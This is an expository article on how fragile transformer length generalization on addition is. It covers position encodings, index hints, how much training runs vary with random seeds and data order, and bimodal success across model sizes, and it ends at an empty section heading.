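# Fragility and Seed Sensitivity of Length Generalization in Arithmetic

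## Length extrapolation in addition and what a random seed controls

Length generalization, or extrapolation, is correct performance on inputs longer than any in a model's training data. The usual test in arithmetic is the addition of whole numbers. Researchers train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to add numbers with up to N digits, then test it on longer numbers. Lengths up to N are called in-distribution, and longer ones are called out-of-distribution.

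Someone who has learned column addition on three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit numbers, because the method is the same at every length. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore treat success on 20-digit problems after training on 10-digit ones as an indication, though not proof, that a model has learned the correct algorithm. They neither expect nor observe perfect accuracy at arbitrary lengths, and they attribute some of the drop in accuracy to finite numerical precision and training noise.

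Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained from scratch on sums alone, where the experimenter knows the length of the longest training sum. The training text of large pretrained language models contains sums of unknown length, so it is hard to tell which test sums are out-of-distribution for them. Findings about one kind of model therefore need a separate check before they are applied to the other.

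Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) provide a good reference case for the small models in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained a six-layer model with 25 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits and tested it at lengths up to 100, with 1,000 sums per length. For each training sum, they drew a length at random and then two numbers of that length.

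They scored by exact match, the share of test problems whose whole answer is correct. This measure is harsh, and more so for longer answers. If a model got each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, its exact match would be about 66% on 41-digit answers and 36% on 101-digit answers. Even at 99.9% per digit, it would get only about 90% of 101-digit answers right.

### The carry rule and the ways of writing a sum

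Column addition starts from the units. Let a and b be the two digits in a column and c the carry coming in, which is 0 in the units column. Then:

output digit = (a + b + c) mod 10

next carry = floor((a + b + c) / 10)

Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit of the total and "floor" rounds down. The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. For 347 + 685 the rule gives 1032:

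| Column | a | b | c | Total | Output digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 | 8 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digits in the hundreds column add to 9, which would not produce a carry, but the carry from the tens column raises the total to 10, so the hundreds column carries too. A carry chain is a carry that starts in one column and passes through one or more further columns. Long chains are rare with random digits because two digits add to exactly 9 only one time in ten, so a carry passes through the next five columns about once in 100,000 cases.

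A transformer receives an addition problem as a string of tokens, the units of text it processes, which here are single characters. It produces the answer by next-token prediction, assigning a probability to each possible next token given all the tokens so far. Under greedy decoding, the usual choice for arithmetic, the program appends the most probable token and runs the model again. The model therefore writes the answer from left to right, so the order of the digits determines which one it has to produce first.

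In standard format, the model outputs the most significant digit first, and that digit may depend on every column to its right. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 444 + 556 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one operand can change the whole answer, including its first digit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and, as Zhou, Bradley and colleagues point out, cannot directly run a loop with one step per column within a single prediction. Generating the answer one digit at a time provides an outer loop, but in standard format it runs from left to right, while carries move from right to left.

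Reversed format puts the least significant digit first in both operands and in the answer. Predicting each answer digit then requires only the two operand digits in its column and the carry from the previous column. The carry isn't written down, but it can be inferred from the previous column, which produced a carry exactly when its output digit is smaller than the sum of its two operand digits. In the units column above, 2 is less than 7 + 5, so there was a carry.

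Index hints are marker tokens that label digits of equal place value in the operands and the answer. Zhou, Alon and colleagues, who credit the idea to Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, combined them with reversed format and padded each number with a zero to leave room for an extra digit. The sum looks like this in the different notations:

| Format | 347 + 685 = 1032 |
|---|---|
| Standard | `347+685=1032` |
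| Reversed | `743+586=2301` |
| Standard with index hints | `a0b3c4d7+a0b6c8d5=a1b0c3d2` |
| Reversed with index hints | `a7b4c3d0+a5b8c6d0=a2b3c0d1` |

For each example, the 2024 experiment drew its hints as a run of consecutive markers from an ordered list of 102, so the hints did not always begin at `a`. Training on sums of up to 40 digits therefore still covered, in order, every marker a 100-digit sum would need.

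### How a transformer finds a digit

Attention moves information between tokens. Every token has a vector, a list of numbers, and each attention layer multiplies that vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between the token at position i and an earlier token at position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer returns the average of the values, weighted by them. If one weight is close to one, the layer has in effect copied information from a single token. Addition requires this kind of selective copying, since attention should fall on the tens digits of the two operands when the model is about to output the tens digit of the sum.

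That score does not depend on the tokens' positions. A position encoding is how a transformer receives or infers each token's position, and five kinds matter for the work on addition.

Absolute encoding attaches a vector to each position and combines it with the token's own vector before the first layer. The position vectors are either learned or computed from fixed sine and cosine functions. A weakness of learned vectors is that training never adjusts the vector for position 200 if no training input reaches that position.

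Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. It is simple and common, but according to Zhou, Alon and colleagues, its length generalization is limited, and the known methods for extending it to longer texts do not necessarily help on tasks where the model has to learn an algorithm.

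A transformer can also work without any positional encoding (NoPE) if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token attends to one token and the tenth attends to ten, and the layers can use this difference to determine token order.

Additive relative encodings leave the vectors alone and add a number b(i, j), the bias, to each attention score. In the simplest case the bias falls in a straight line with distance. KerpleLog uses a logarithm instead, with two learned positive numbers r₁ and r₂:

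b(i, j) = −r₁ log(1 + r₂|i − j|)

FIRE, short for functional interpolation for relative positions, has a small neural network f compute the bias from a ratio:

b(i, j) = f( ψ(i − j) / ψ(max{L, i}) ), where ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here i is the position of the attending token, j is the position of the token it attends to, and c and L are learned positive numbers. Because j is never later than i, the distance i − j is always between 0 and i, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. FIRE's network therefore always receives inputs within the range covered in training, whereas KerpleLog's bias keeps falling as distances grow past those in training.

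Randomized position encoding is used in addition to the other schemes. During training, each example gets position numbers drawn at random, in increasing order, from a range larger than any test input needs. Ten tokens might get the numbers 3, 17, 18, 42 and so on. The model has therefore been trained on large position numbers before it is tested on long inputs. The drawback is that the difference between two position numbers no longer gives the count of tokens between them.

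### Matching digits is harder than summing them

At each step of addition, the model has to find the right pair of digits and add them together with the carry. Zhou, Alon and colleagues call the first part operand identification and consider it the main difficulty in length generalization.

The summing part involves only 200 cases, because each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry has two. Millions of training sums cover each case many times, and going from 40 digits to 100 introduces no new ones.

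Matching does change with length. Suppose two N-digit numbers are written in reversed format without hints or padding, with one token per character. When the model is about to output any digit of the answer, the matching digit of the second operand is N tokens before the latest token, and the matching digit of the first operand is 2N + 1 tokens before it. In `743+586=`, those distances are 3 and 7. They are 40 and 81 for 40-digit operands, and 100 and 201 for 100-digit operands. A model that has learned a separate rule for each distance in its training data has no rule for 201. It needs a rule that computes the distance from the length of the operands, or one that doesn't use distances. The training data doesn't force the model to learn such a rule, because a set of separate rules can fit lengths 1 to 40 just as well.

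FIRE does not remove this difficulty on its own. With c = 1 and a small L, when the model outputs the first digit of a 40-digit sum, the ratio for the correct digit of the second operand is about 0.84. In a 100-digit sum it is about 0.87. The network f has received 0.87 as an input before, but at the same step of the 40-digit sum that value belonged to tokens five or six places further back than the correct digit.

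Index hints let the model find the digits it needs without relying on distances. If it has just produced the marker `c`, it can look for the earlier `c` in each operand and take the digit that follows. Transformers often develop attention patterns of this kind, called induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and use what came after it. The rule "find the same marker" is the same at 10 digits and at 100. The only remaining requirement is that the markers themselves be familiar, which is why the hints start at random points.

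Mistakes just past the training range fit this account. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models without hints on up to 10 digits and examined their errors on 11-digit sums. A common error was to add the digits next to the correct ones instead. Placing matching digits side by side in the input did not improve length generalization. The misalignment moved to the output, where the models wrote digits next to their correct positions. How much each format or encoding helps depends on which others it is combined with.

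### What a seed fixes, and what it leaves open

A run is one complete training of one model. Training consumes random numbers in several places, and a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices by starting the random-number generator in a known state. In work on addition it may govern any of the following:

- the initial weights, which the program draws from a probability distribution before training begins;
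- the order in which the training examples arrive;
- the sampling of examples, meaning which of the astronomically many possible sums occur at all, together with the random hint markers and random positions where a recipe uses them;
- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. The 25-million-parameter model above used none.

If the training program generates addition problems as it runs, a single stream of random numbers determines both which problems are sampled and their order. With a stored dataset, sampling and ordering are separate steps that can have separate seeds.

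To measure how much one source of randomness contributes, researchers vary it and hold the others constant. Summers and Dinneen (2021) did this with small image classifiers in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, using 100 runs per source. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when every seed was fixed and the only randomness left came from the low-level graphics-processor library. They traced the similarity to instability in training, where a tiny change can make two runs diverge. In one pair of runs, they changed a single weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, and after three passes through the data one model had 41% accuracy and the other 31%. By the end of training, the gap had closed to about a tenth of a point. The study used ordinary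 test images, so it doesn't measure how much runs differ on inputs longer than those in training.

A run with a fixed seed may repeat exactly on one machine and still differ from an identical run on another model of processor, as *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Among software causes, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists autotuning, where the library picks among several algorithms for the same operation, and atomic operations, where parallel threads update the same memory location in no fixed order.

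A random seed does not control this nondeterminism. Researchers can only switch it off, which slowed operations by about 15% in the library that Summers and Dinneen tested. Large-scale training can also be deterministic. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model with an end-to-end deterministic training stack.

A random seed can control less of training than users think. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained a vision-language model under three seeds and later disclosed that the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling. All three runs went through the examples in the same order, so the spread they reported doesn't include variation from data order. A seed can also control more than intended by default. In the training code that *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different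 Jailbreaks* (2026) describes, the data order uses the initialization seed if its own setting is left empty, so changing that seed changes both.

Even published model collections can be mislabelled. *PolyPythias* (2025) presents 45 pretraining runs of small language models for studying the effect of the seed, which sets both initial weights and data order. The suite also includes variants meant to differ from the original model only in initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared the released files and found that these variants had different weights at step 0 but exactly the original's weights at step 1. The variants also shared the original's data order, so the only remaining difference at step 1 was a trace of one early gradient in the optimizer state. Even so, by the end of training their weights were about as far from the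 original's as those of models that had the original's initial weights but saw the data in a different order.

Tang and colleagues also retrained the original model with the same seeds but on 8 GPUs instead of 32, which changes the order in which they add up gradients. The study measured how readily one model picks up another's preferences. By that measure, the rerun was only about as close to the original as a model trained from the same initial weights on differently ordered data.

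In their addition experiments, Zhou, Alon and colleagues used separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order. They trained all 15 combinations of three weight seeds and five data-order seeds, so comparing two runs that share one seed can show the effect of changing the other.

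## How far results for addition differ between training runs

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained models on sums of at most 40 digits. The best model solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums, but other runs of the same recipe did far worse. The recipe combined reversed format, index hints, FIRE and randomized position encoding. Each run took 50,000 training steps, with 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for a total of about 13 billion tokens.

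Going from 40 digits to 100 extends the length by a factor of 2.5, while the four earlier methods in the paper's comparison had factors between 1.0 and 1.5. The factor also depended on the training length. Models trained on up to 30 digits reached 45, those trained on up to 20 reached 25, and those trained on up to 10 did not extrapolate at all. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because the 10-digit models had 120 million training sums and the 40-digit models only 30 million.

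### Ten runs of one recipe

The 98% figure comes from the best of ten runs. All ten received the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. After 10,000 steps, they all had near-zero training loss and perfect in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy varied widely beyond 40 digits. Zhou and colleagues plot the runs as curves and give no mean or standard deviation, but their error analysis of ten FIRE runs on 100-digit sums excludes two runs whose accuracy was near zero.

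Sampling error in the test is too small to matter here, because with 1,000 test sums per length, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 1.6 percentage points. Exact-match scoring matters more, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. If digit errors were independent, a run that scored 1% on 101-digit answers would still get about 95.5% of the digits right, so a run that looks like a complete failure could be adding most columns correctly.

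As with FIRE, results varied across ten runs each with RoPE, KerpleLog and NoPE, and neither a larger model nor stronger regularization removed the variation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used hundreds of seeds instead of ten on a similar task, with RoPE, reversed answers and index hints. The accuracy of its models, trained on up to 35 digits, already varied between seeds at 40 digits.

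### Crossing weight seeds with data orders

Ten runs on one data order can't show whether data order matters too. In the grid of three weight seeds and five data-order seeds, accuracy on long sums varied considerably between data orders, even with the same initial weights. Models with certain initial weights, however, extrapolated well under different orders. Zhou and colleagues liken these weights to a "lucky weight ticket", after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that can do equally well.

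In an appendix caption they describe ten runs, using two weight seeds and five data seeds, but they don't explain whether these are ten of the fifteen. If only these ten were run, any claim about lucky weights would rest on two sets of initial weights instead of three.

A standard statistical model makes it clearer what such a grid can show. Let y be the accuracy of the run with weight seed i and data-order seed j:

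yᵢⱼ = μ + wᵢ + dⱼ + (wd)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean over the whole grid. The weight effect wᵢ is how much better or worse weight seed i does, on average, than the mean, and dⱼ is the same for data order j. The interaction (wd)ᵢⱼ is the part specific to that pair, for instance when weights do well only with one data order. The residual eᵢⱼ is the part that would change if someone repeated the run with the same two seeds. It includes rounding differences between graphics processors and chance variation in the test sample.

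The fifteen runs provide 15 degrees of freedom. Estimating the mean uses one, the weight effects two, the order effects four and the interactions eight, which leaves none for the residual. With one run per cell, the interaction (wd)ᵢⱼ therefore can't be separated from the residual eᵢⱼ, and only their sum can be estimated.

An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
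|---|---|---|
| Weight seed A | 90% | 80% |
| Weight seed B | 70% | 10% |

Only repeated runs in the same cell, meaning the same seed and data order, can show whether seed A resists changes in order better than seed B. With one run per cell, changing the order lowers the score by 10 points for seed A and 60 for seed B. But if seed B with order 2 usually scores 60% and this one run went badly, then the usual drop is 10 points for both seeds and there is no interaction. Running each of the fifteen cells twice would take thirty runs, and the differences within cells would measure the residual.

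The residual may well be large. The small image classifiers described earlier varied almost as much with every seed fixed as when only the initial weights changed. Because variances add, the residual would account for about nine tenths of the variance in the runs with different initial weights. Nobody seems to have measured this for long sums.

There is similar, tentative evidence from language-model pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models in sets of five. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If weights and order had separate, additive effects and nothing else contributed, the last figure would be about 0.0105. The lower observed figure suggests that more than half of the variance comes from the interaction between weights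 and order and from residual variation, both of which are present in all three sets. With only five runs per set, this is a rough estimate.

Runs that all score near 100% have little room to vary, so the lucky weights' apparent resistance to data order may only reflect their high average. Three weight seeds are also too few to estimate the variation between seeds precisely. Assuming a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between seeds would run from about half to six times the estimate. With two seeds, it would run from a little under half to 32 times the estimate.

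A much larger grid, on a task other than arithmetic, has the same gap. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers from scratch on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a new task) and tested it on combinations of cities absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. To find out whether the initial weights or the data order was responsible for this spread, they trained all ninety new pairings of the initial weights and data orders from ten of the runs.

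Initial weights from high-scoring runs did not tend to do well with other data orders, so there was little sign that some weights are better in general. The correlation between a run's original score and the average score of its weights with other orders was −0.12, and the corresponding correlation for data orders was 0.02. The weights from the run with the best original score averaged only 0.15 with the other nine orders. Yang and Park take this as evidence of an interaction between initial weights and data order, but they point out that each combination was run only once. Large residual variation would produce the same pattern, because high scores would then be due partly to chance.

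They did repeat the fine-tuning stage, so the variance due to pretraining can be separated from the variance due to fine-tuning. Across 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining run accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy. It accounted for 90% across seven models chosen to span the range from bad to best, but choosing models from the extremes overstates the effect of the pretraining seed.

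*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also used separate seeds for data order and weights, and found that the two affected out-of-distribution accuracy about equally. The study used three data-order seeds and five weight seeds, but compared the range of accuracy across three of each, since a range tends to widen as runs are added. Neither source affected in-distribution accuracy, but changing one of them shifted out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90% in the most extreme case.

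### Five runs on the same data

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found large differences between runs in a different kind of addition experiment. They trained six-layer RoPE models from scratch on reversed addition with up to 16 digits, together with related tasks on up to 32 digits. In one version the related tasks were adding each column without carries and marking the columns that produce a carry, and in another the related task was subtraction.

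Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. When models also trained on longer related tasks, the best runs could often add numbers about as long as those in the related tasks. Models did not learn to add long numbers when the companion task was to copy the first of two long numbers, so longer inputs alone were not enough. Adding numbers as long as those in a related task is a milder test than going from 40 digits to 100, because the model has already processed 32-digit inputs and only adding them is new.

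Cai and colleagues made five runs for each combination of tasks, and the runs differed noticeably in how far they extrapolated. They attribute this variability entirely to the initial weights, since all five runs used the same dataset. This does rule out different training examples as the cause, but in the model above, runs with the same data and different initial weights still differ in the weight effect, the interaction and the residual. To exclude the residual, they would have to repeat at least one run with the same initial weights. The ten FIRE runs have the same limitation.

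The transfer also appeared in SmolLM-360M, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning on the same kinds of tasks. In a separate test, the model extrapolated further on addition when fine-tuning started from later pretraining checkpoints. The finding about initialization doesn't apply to this model, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights.

### Movement within a run, and what the loss can predict

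Accuracy on long sums can also vary within a single training run. Zhou and colleagues tested copies of the model saved at different points in training (checkpoints) on sums of 30, 50, 70 and 90 digits. Accuracy at 30 digits, which is inside the training range, was nearly perfect early on and stayed there. On longer sums, accuracy mostly rose during training with FIRE but was more volatile with the other encodings. In some cases it jumped suddenly while accuracy within the training range did not change.

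Cai and colleagues saw the same thing at shorter lengths. Their models' accuracy on additions of 1 to 16 digits improved quickly and then held steady, but between 17 and 32 digits it fluctuated a great deal during training.

The final score of a run depends partly on when training stopped. If the accuracy of two runs at 90 digits moved by 20 points between neighbouring checkpoints, a 15-point gap between their final scores would be weak evidence that one seed is better than the other. To compare seeds fairly, a researcher needs to know how much each run's accuracy varies near the end of training.

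In-distribution loss gives almost no help in choosing among runs that have all mastered the training lengths. The ten FIRE runs had nearly identical losses but very different accuracy on long sums. Within a run, the loss stays close to zero while accuracy on long sums rises or falls. Loss can still help rule out weaker models, since a model that can't add 30-digit numbers is unlikely to add 90-digit ones.

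Yang and Park tested this more strictly in their geometry task. They fine-tuned 266 of their runs from the point where each first reached a held-out loss of 0.960 ± 0.005. Accuracy on the new combinations still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. Loss at the end of pretraining correlated with accuracy, at −0.41, but was not enough to identify the best runs. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, two were among the fifteen most accurate, about as many as expected by chance.

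Earlier work had found a gap of this kind in pretrained models. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Models of every size did well at the training lengths, 10 to 21 bits, and failed on longer strings.

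They also found that models with the same architecture, the same data and roughly the same in-distribution loss extrapolated very differently when trained with different learning rates or batch sizes. This comparison didn't test the effect of seeds, and most of the runs failed. On addition, Zhou and colleagues found both near-perfect and near-zero accuracy among runs with identical settings, which considerably strengthens the case against using in-distribution loss to predict extrapolation.

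The failures on parity appear to come from a shortcut. When Anil and colleagues fixed the length at 30 bits and trained models on strings with 10 to 20 ones, accuracy outside that range was no better than guessing. This suggested to them that the models were counting the ones and had learned which counts are even, which doesn't work for counts not seen in training. However, a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model, given a few worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, could apply the steps in those examples to much longer problems.

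### Where runs agree

No direct repeat of the 3 × 5 grid seems to have appeared since 2024. The closest recent work on addition is by Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*. They trained models from scratch on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60. Some were standard transformers and others were looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. The standard deviation of out-of-distribution accuracy across runs differed greatly between the two kinds:

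| Model | Standard deviation across runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard, 3 layers | 0.9 |
| Standard, 60 layers | 0.5 |
| Looped, 20 passes | 8.7 |
| Looped, one pass per digit | 12.2 |

The standard transformers varied little between runs because they all failed, with accuracy dropping sharply once the sums were longer than those in training. Some of the looped models extrapolated far beyond 20 digits, while others collapsed almost at once. Fixing only the initial weights or only the data order left the same kind of instability, as expected if the interaction and residual are large, since both remain when only one seed is fixed. The looped models' scores use the best number of passes for each sum, chosen using the correct answer, so they show what a model could do with an ideal stopping rule. Randomly varying the number of passes during training reduced the spread between runs.

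Runs also agree when they all succeed. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to follow five coloured balls through a series of swaps. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, three runs of a seven-layer standard model averaged 100% exact match at the training lengths, 28.1% at 11 to 19 swaps and 0.0% at 20 to 40. The runs could have differed much only at 11 to 19 swaps, because an average of 0% or 100% requires every run to score the same. Comparing seeds at a single test length can therefore make a method look stable simply because the test was too easy or too hard.

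Copying is a better example of agreement between runs, because the runs extrapolated a long way. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports three runs of a model with a position scheme named VO-Rotation, trained on strings of up to 2,000 characters. The test strings had 2,008 to 5,000 characters, so the longest were 2.5 times the maximum training length, the same factor as in the addition experiment. Mean accuracy was 98.0% on random strings, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and 99.8% on strings of one repeated character, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

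Copying requires a model to find the right position but not to handle carries, so the result doesn't show that addition could be equally stable. Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If one run in five failed, as with the two near-zero runs among the ten with FIRE, all three runs would succeed about half the time.

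## Success and failure as two separate groups of runs

Ten runs can show that a recipe is unreliable, but they are too few to show the shape of the distribution. Accuracy on long sums might vary smoothly from bad to good, or it might be bimodal, with one cluster of failures, one of successes, and few runs in between. If it is bimodal, hardly any runs may have an accuracy near the average.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models from scratch at each of fourteen sizes for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026). The task was reversed addition with index hints, using numbers of up to 35 digits in training and 40 digits in testing. Worked examples preceded each problem. Each run took 30,000 steps and processed just under a billion tokens, about a thirteenth of the training in the 100-digit experiment. One seed fixed both the initial weights and the order of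 the examples, so the study measures their joint effect.

An attention layer is made up of heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, so that each can attend to different tokens. One series of models had six layers and varied in width from 1 to 12 heads per layer. The other had eight heads per layer and varied in depth from 1 to 12 layers.

### The histograms and the minimum capacity

At the smallest size in each series, the histogram of exact match has a single cluster, because no run extrapolates to 40 digits. At many of the larger sizes it has two clusters, and most runs eventually fall in the upper one. On addition, some runs still fail even in the largest models.

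The second cluster appears abruptly as model size increases. The first models to extrapolate already do so well, while others of the same size fail, and there is no intermediate size at which all runs are mediocre. Zhao, Qin and colleagues take the size at which the first successes appear as the minimum capacity for the task, and put it at three layers in the depth series and two heads per layer in the width series.

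They located it by measuring the Wasserstein-2 distance between each size's distribution and that of the largest model. For equal numbers of runs, this means ranking both sets by accuracy, pairing them by rank and taking the root mean square of the differences. If every run scored either 0 or a fixed value d, the distance between two sizes with success rates p₁ and p₂ would be d√|p₁ − p₂|. The measured distance fell sharply at three layers and at two heads, so a substantial share of runs must have started to succeed there.

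These minimums are approximate. The width series goes straight from one head to two, which roughly quadruples the weights in each layer. The paper is also inconsistent about depth, since an appendix lists two-layer models among those with the most strongly bimodal addition results. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Longer training might also produce successes at sizes where 30,000 steps produced none.

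The 40-digit test uses numbers only 1.14 times as long as the longest in training, compared with 2.5 times in the 100-digit experiment. A run in the upper cluster has learned to extrapolate by five digits and may fail at 50 or 60. Minimum capacity here is therefore the minimum needed for a short extrapolation under one training recipe.

### A mixture of two distributions

A simple way to model such results is as a mixture. With probability p, a run's accuracy comes from a success distribution with mean μₛ. Otherwise it comes from a failure distribution with mean μ_f. The mean over all runs is then:

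mean = p μₛ + (1 − p) μ_f

The mode, the most common accuracy, behaves differently. If the two clusters are equally wide and well separated, the mode lies in the failing cluster while p is below one half and in the succeeding cluster once p is above it. In the following invented example, failing runs average 5% at every size:

| Model size | Success rate p | Mean of successful runs | Mean of all runs | Mode |
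|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 11.5% | 5% |
| B | 25% | 72% | 21.8% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 74% | 32.6% | 5% |
| D | 55% | 76% | 44.1% | 76% |
| E | 70% | 78% | 56.1% | 78% |
| F | 85% | 80% | 68.8% | 80% |

Each step up in size raises p by 15 points and the mean by 10 to 13. The mode doesn't move until size D, where it jumps by 71 points, although nothing unusual happens to the models between C and D. Where the jump occurs also depends on the shape of the clusters. If successful runs were twice as spread out as failing ones, their peak would be lower, and the mode would not jump until p passed two thirds, at size E.

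Zhao, Qin and colleagues found this pattern in their addition runs. The mode rises sharply at a certain width or depth, while the mean, the success rate and the average of the successful runs change gradually, except that the success rate also jumps from two layers to three. The mode jumps at a size larger than the minimum capacity, so someone who looked only at typical runs would overestimate how large a model has to be.

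The success rate in these plots is the share of runs above 20% exact match. This threshold is lenient because a run can pass it and still get almost 80% of sums wrong. The threshold hardly matters if the gap between the clusters is empty. If some runs fall between the clusters, a stricter threshold would give a lower success rate and a higher average for the runs that pass.

### Why one scaling curve jumps and another climbs

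A scaling curve plots accuracy against model size, often with a single run at each size. Using the same seed at every size doesn't make the runs' outcomes related, because a seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different shapes. Each point is in effect a separate draw from the mixture of successful and failed runs at that size.

In the invented example, about 41% of such curves would show a single jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the five steps. About 58% would rise and later fall back at least once. Only about 1% would stay in one cluster from A to F, either failing throughout or improving gently from 70% to 80%. Gentle curves become common when nearly all runs succeed at every size in the plot.

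To find the extremes among their real curves, Zhao, Qin and colleagues used two existing measures, each of which divides the total change in accuracy by a typical step between neighbouring sizes. Linearity uses the root mean square step, which a single large jump inflates. Breakthroughness uses the square root of the median squared step, which a single jump barely affects. Take two invented curves that both end at 84%:

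| Accuracy at six sizes (%) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 80, 82, 84 | 2.4 | 42 |
| 0, 17, 34, 50, 67, 84 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

On a counting task, two of their seeds produced curves as different as these with the same training data and settings. They picked these two seeds from hundreds because the curves were extreme, so the pair shows that both shapes occur but not how often.

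This result bears on a dispute about emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. One side holds that such a skill becomes learnable at that size. But if runs are a mixture of successes and failures, the skill may be learnable in much smaller models, with the chance of learning it rising gradually with size. The jump is still real between a run that has the skill and one that doesn't.

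### Whether exact match creates the clusters

Sceptics of emergence argue that many sudden jumps in performance come from how models are scored. If so, exact-match scoring could turn small differences between runs into large ones.

Exact-match scoring could produce the failing cluster. Suppose per-digit accuracy were spread evenly between 90% and 100% across runs, with independent errors. On 41-digit answers, about 62% of the runs would then score below 20% exact match, but only about 5% would score above 80%, so there would be a cluster at the bottom but not at the top. Scoring could account for both clusters only if many runs also had per-digit accuracy close to 100%, which is quite possible in a task that models can learn almost perfectly.

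Zhao, Qin and colleagues therefore rescored the runs with a continuous measure:

error(f, X) = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ L(f(x₀ … xᵢ₋₁), xᵢ)

Here f is the model, X is the set of test examples, and L is the loss on token i of example x, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The score is the largest token loss in each answer, averaged over the examples. The model receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one wrong digit can't affect the predictions after it. Small changes in the token losses can only change the score slightly.

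They take the largest loss because errors are rare, and an average over tokens would hide them. Suppose a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 at 40 positions in an answer and 0.05 at the remaining one. Its average loss is about 0.08, the same as for a model that gives every correct digit 0.92 and would get the whole answer right. The largest loss is 3.0 for the first model and 0.08 for the second.

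On addition, the runs still form two clusters under this score, most clearly at sizes where exact match is strongly bimodal. Good runs will gather near zero under any score of this kind because a loss can't be negative, so the separate peak among the failing runs is stronger evidence that exact match alone didn't create the clusters. On the counting task, that peak is broader and less distinct. The runs also form two clusters on both tasks under a related score, which takes the lowest probability given to any correct token in each answer and averages it over answers.

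Both scores use only the worst token in each answer, so they show that failing runs make on average at least one serious mistake per answer, but not how many.

### When larger models do worse on average

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes out every whole number from the first to the second, as in `5, 9 >, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9`. Zhao, Qin and colleagues did 250 training runs for each model size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested the models on sequences of 60, a much larger extrapolation than in addition. One-layer models of every width failed at length 60, although all were nearly perfect at length 30. About a quarter of the two-layer runs failed, and the failing cluster disappeared in the widest and deepest models.

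In the series that varied width, mean accuracy fell over a range of sizes and then rose again. Over the range where it fell, the average accuracy of successful runs, here those above 50%, kept rising, but the share of runs that succeeded fell. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the success rate drops from 90% to 60% while successful runs improve from 80% to 85% accuracy and failing runs stay at 10%, the overall mean falls from 73% to 55%.

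The rise among successful runs may partly reflect how the threshold selects them. If a run drops from 55% to 45% in a wider model, it leaves the successful group and the group's average goes up. Comparing a fixed top fraction of runs at each size, such as the best half, could check for this.

Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) had concluded in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that depth affects the likelihood of success, while width improves the average performance of successful runs. The U-shaped curve doesn't fit this clean division, because width changed the likelihood of success on counting.

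### Evidence from pretrained language models

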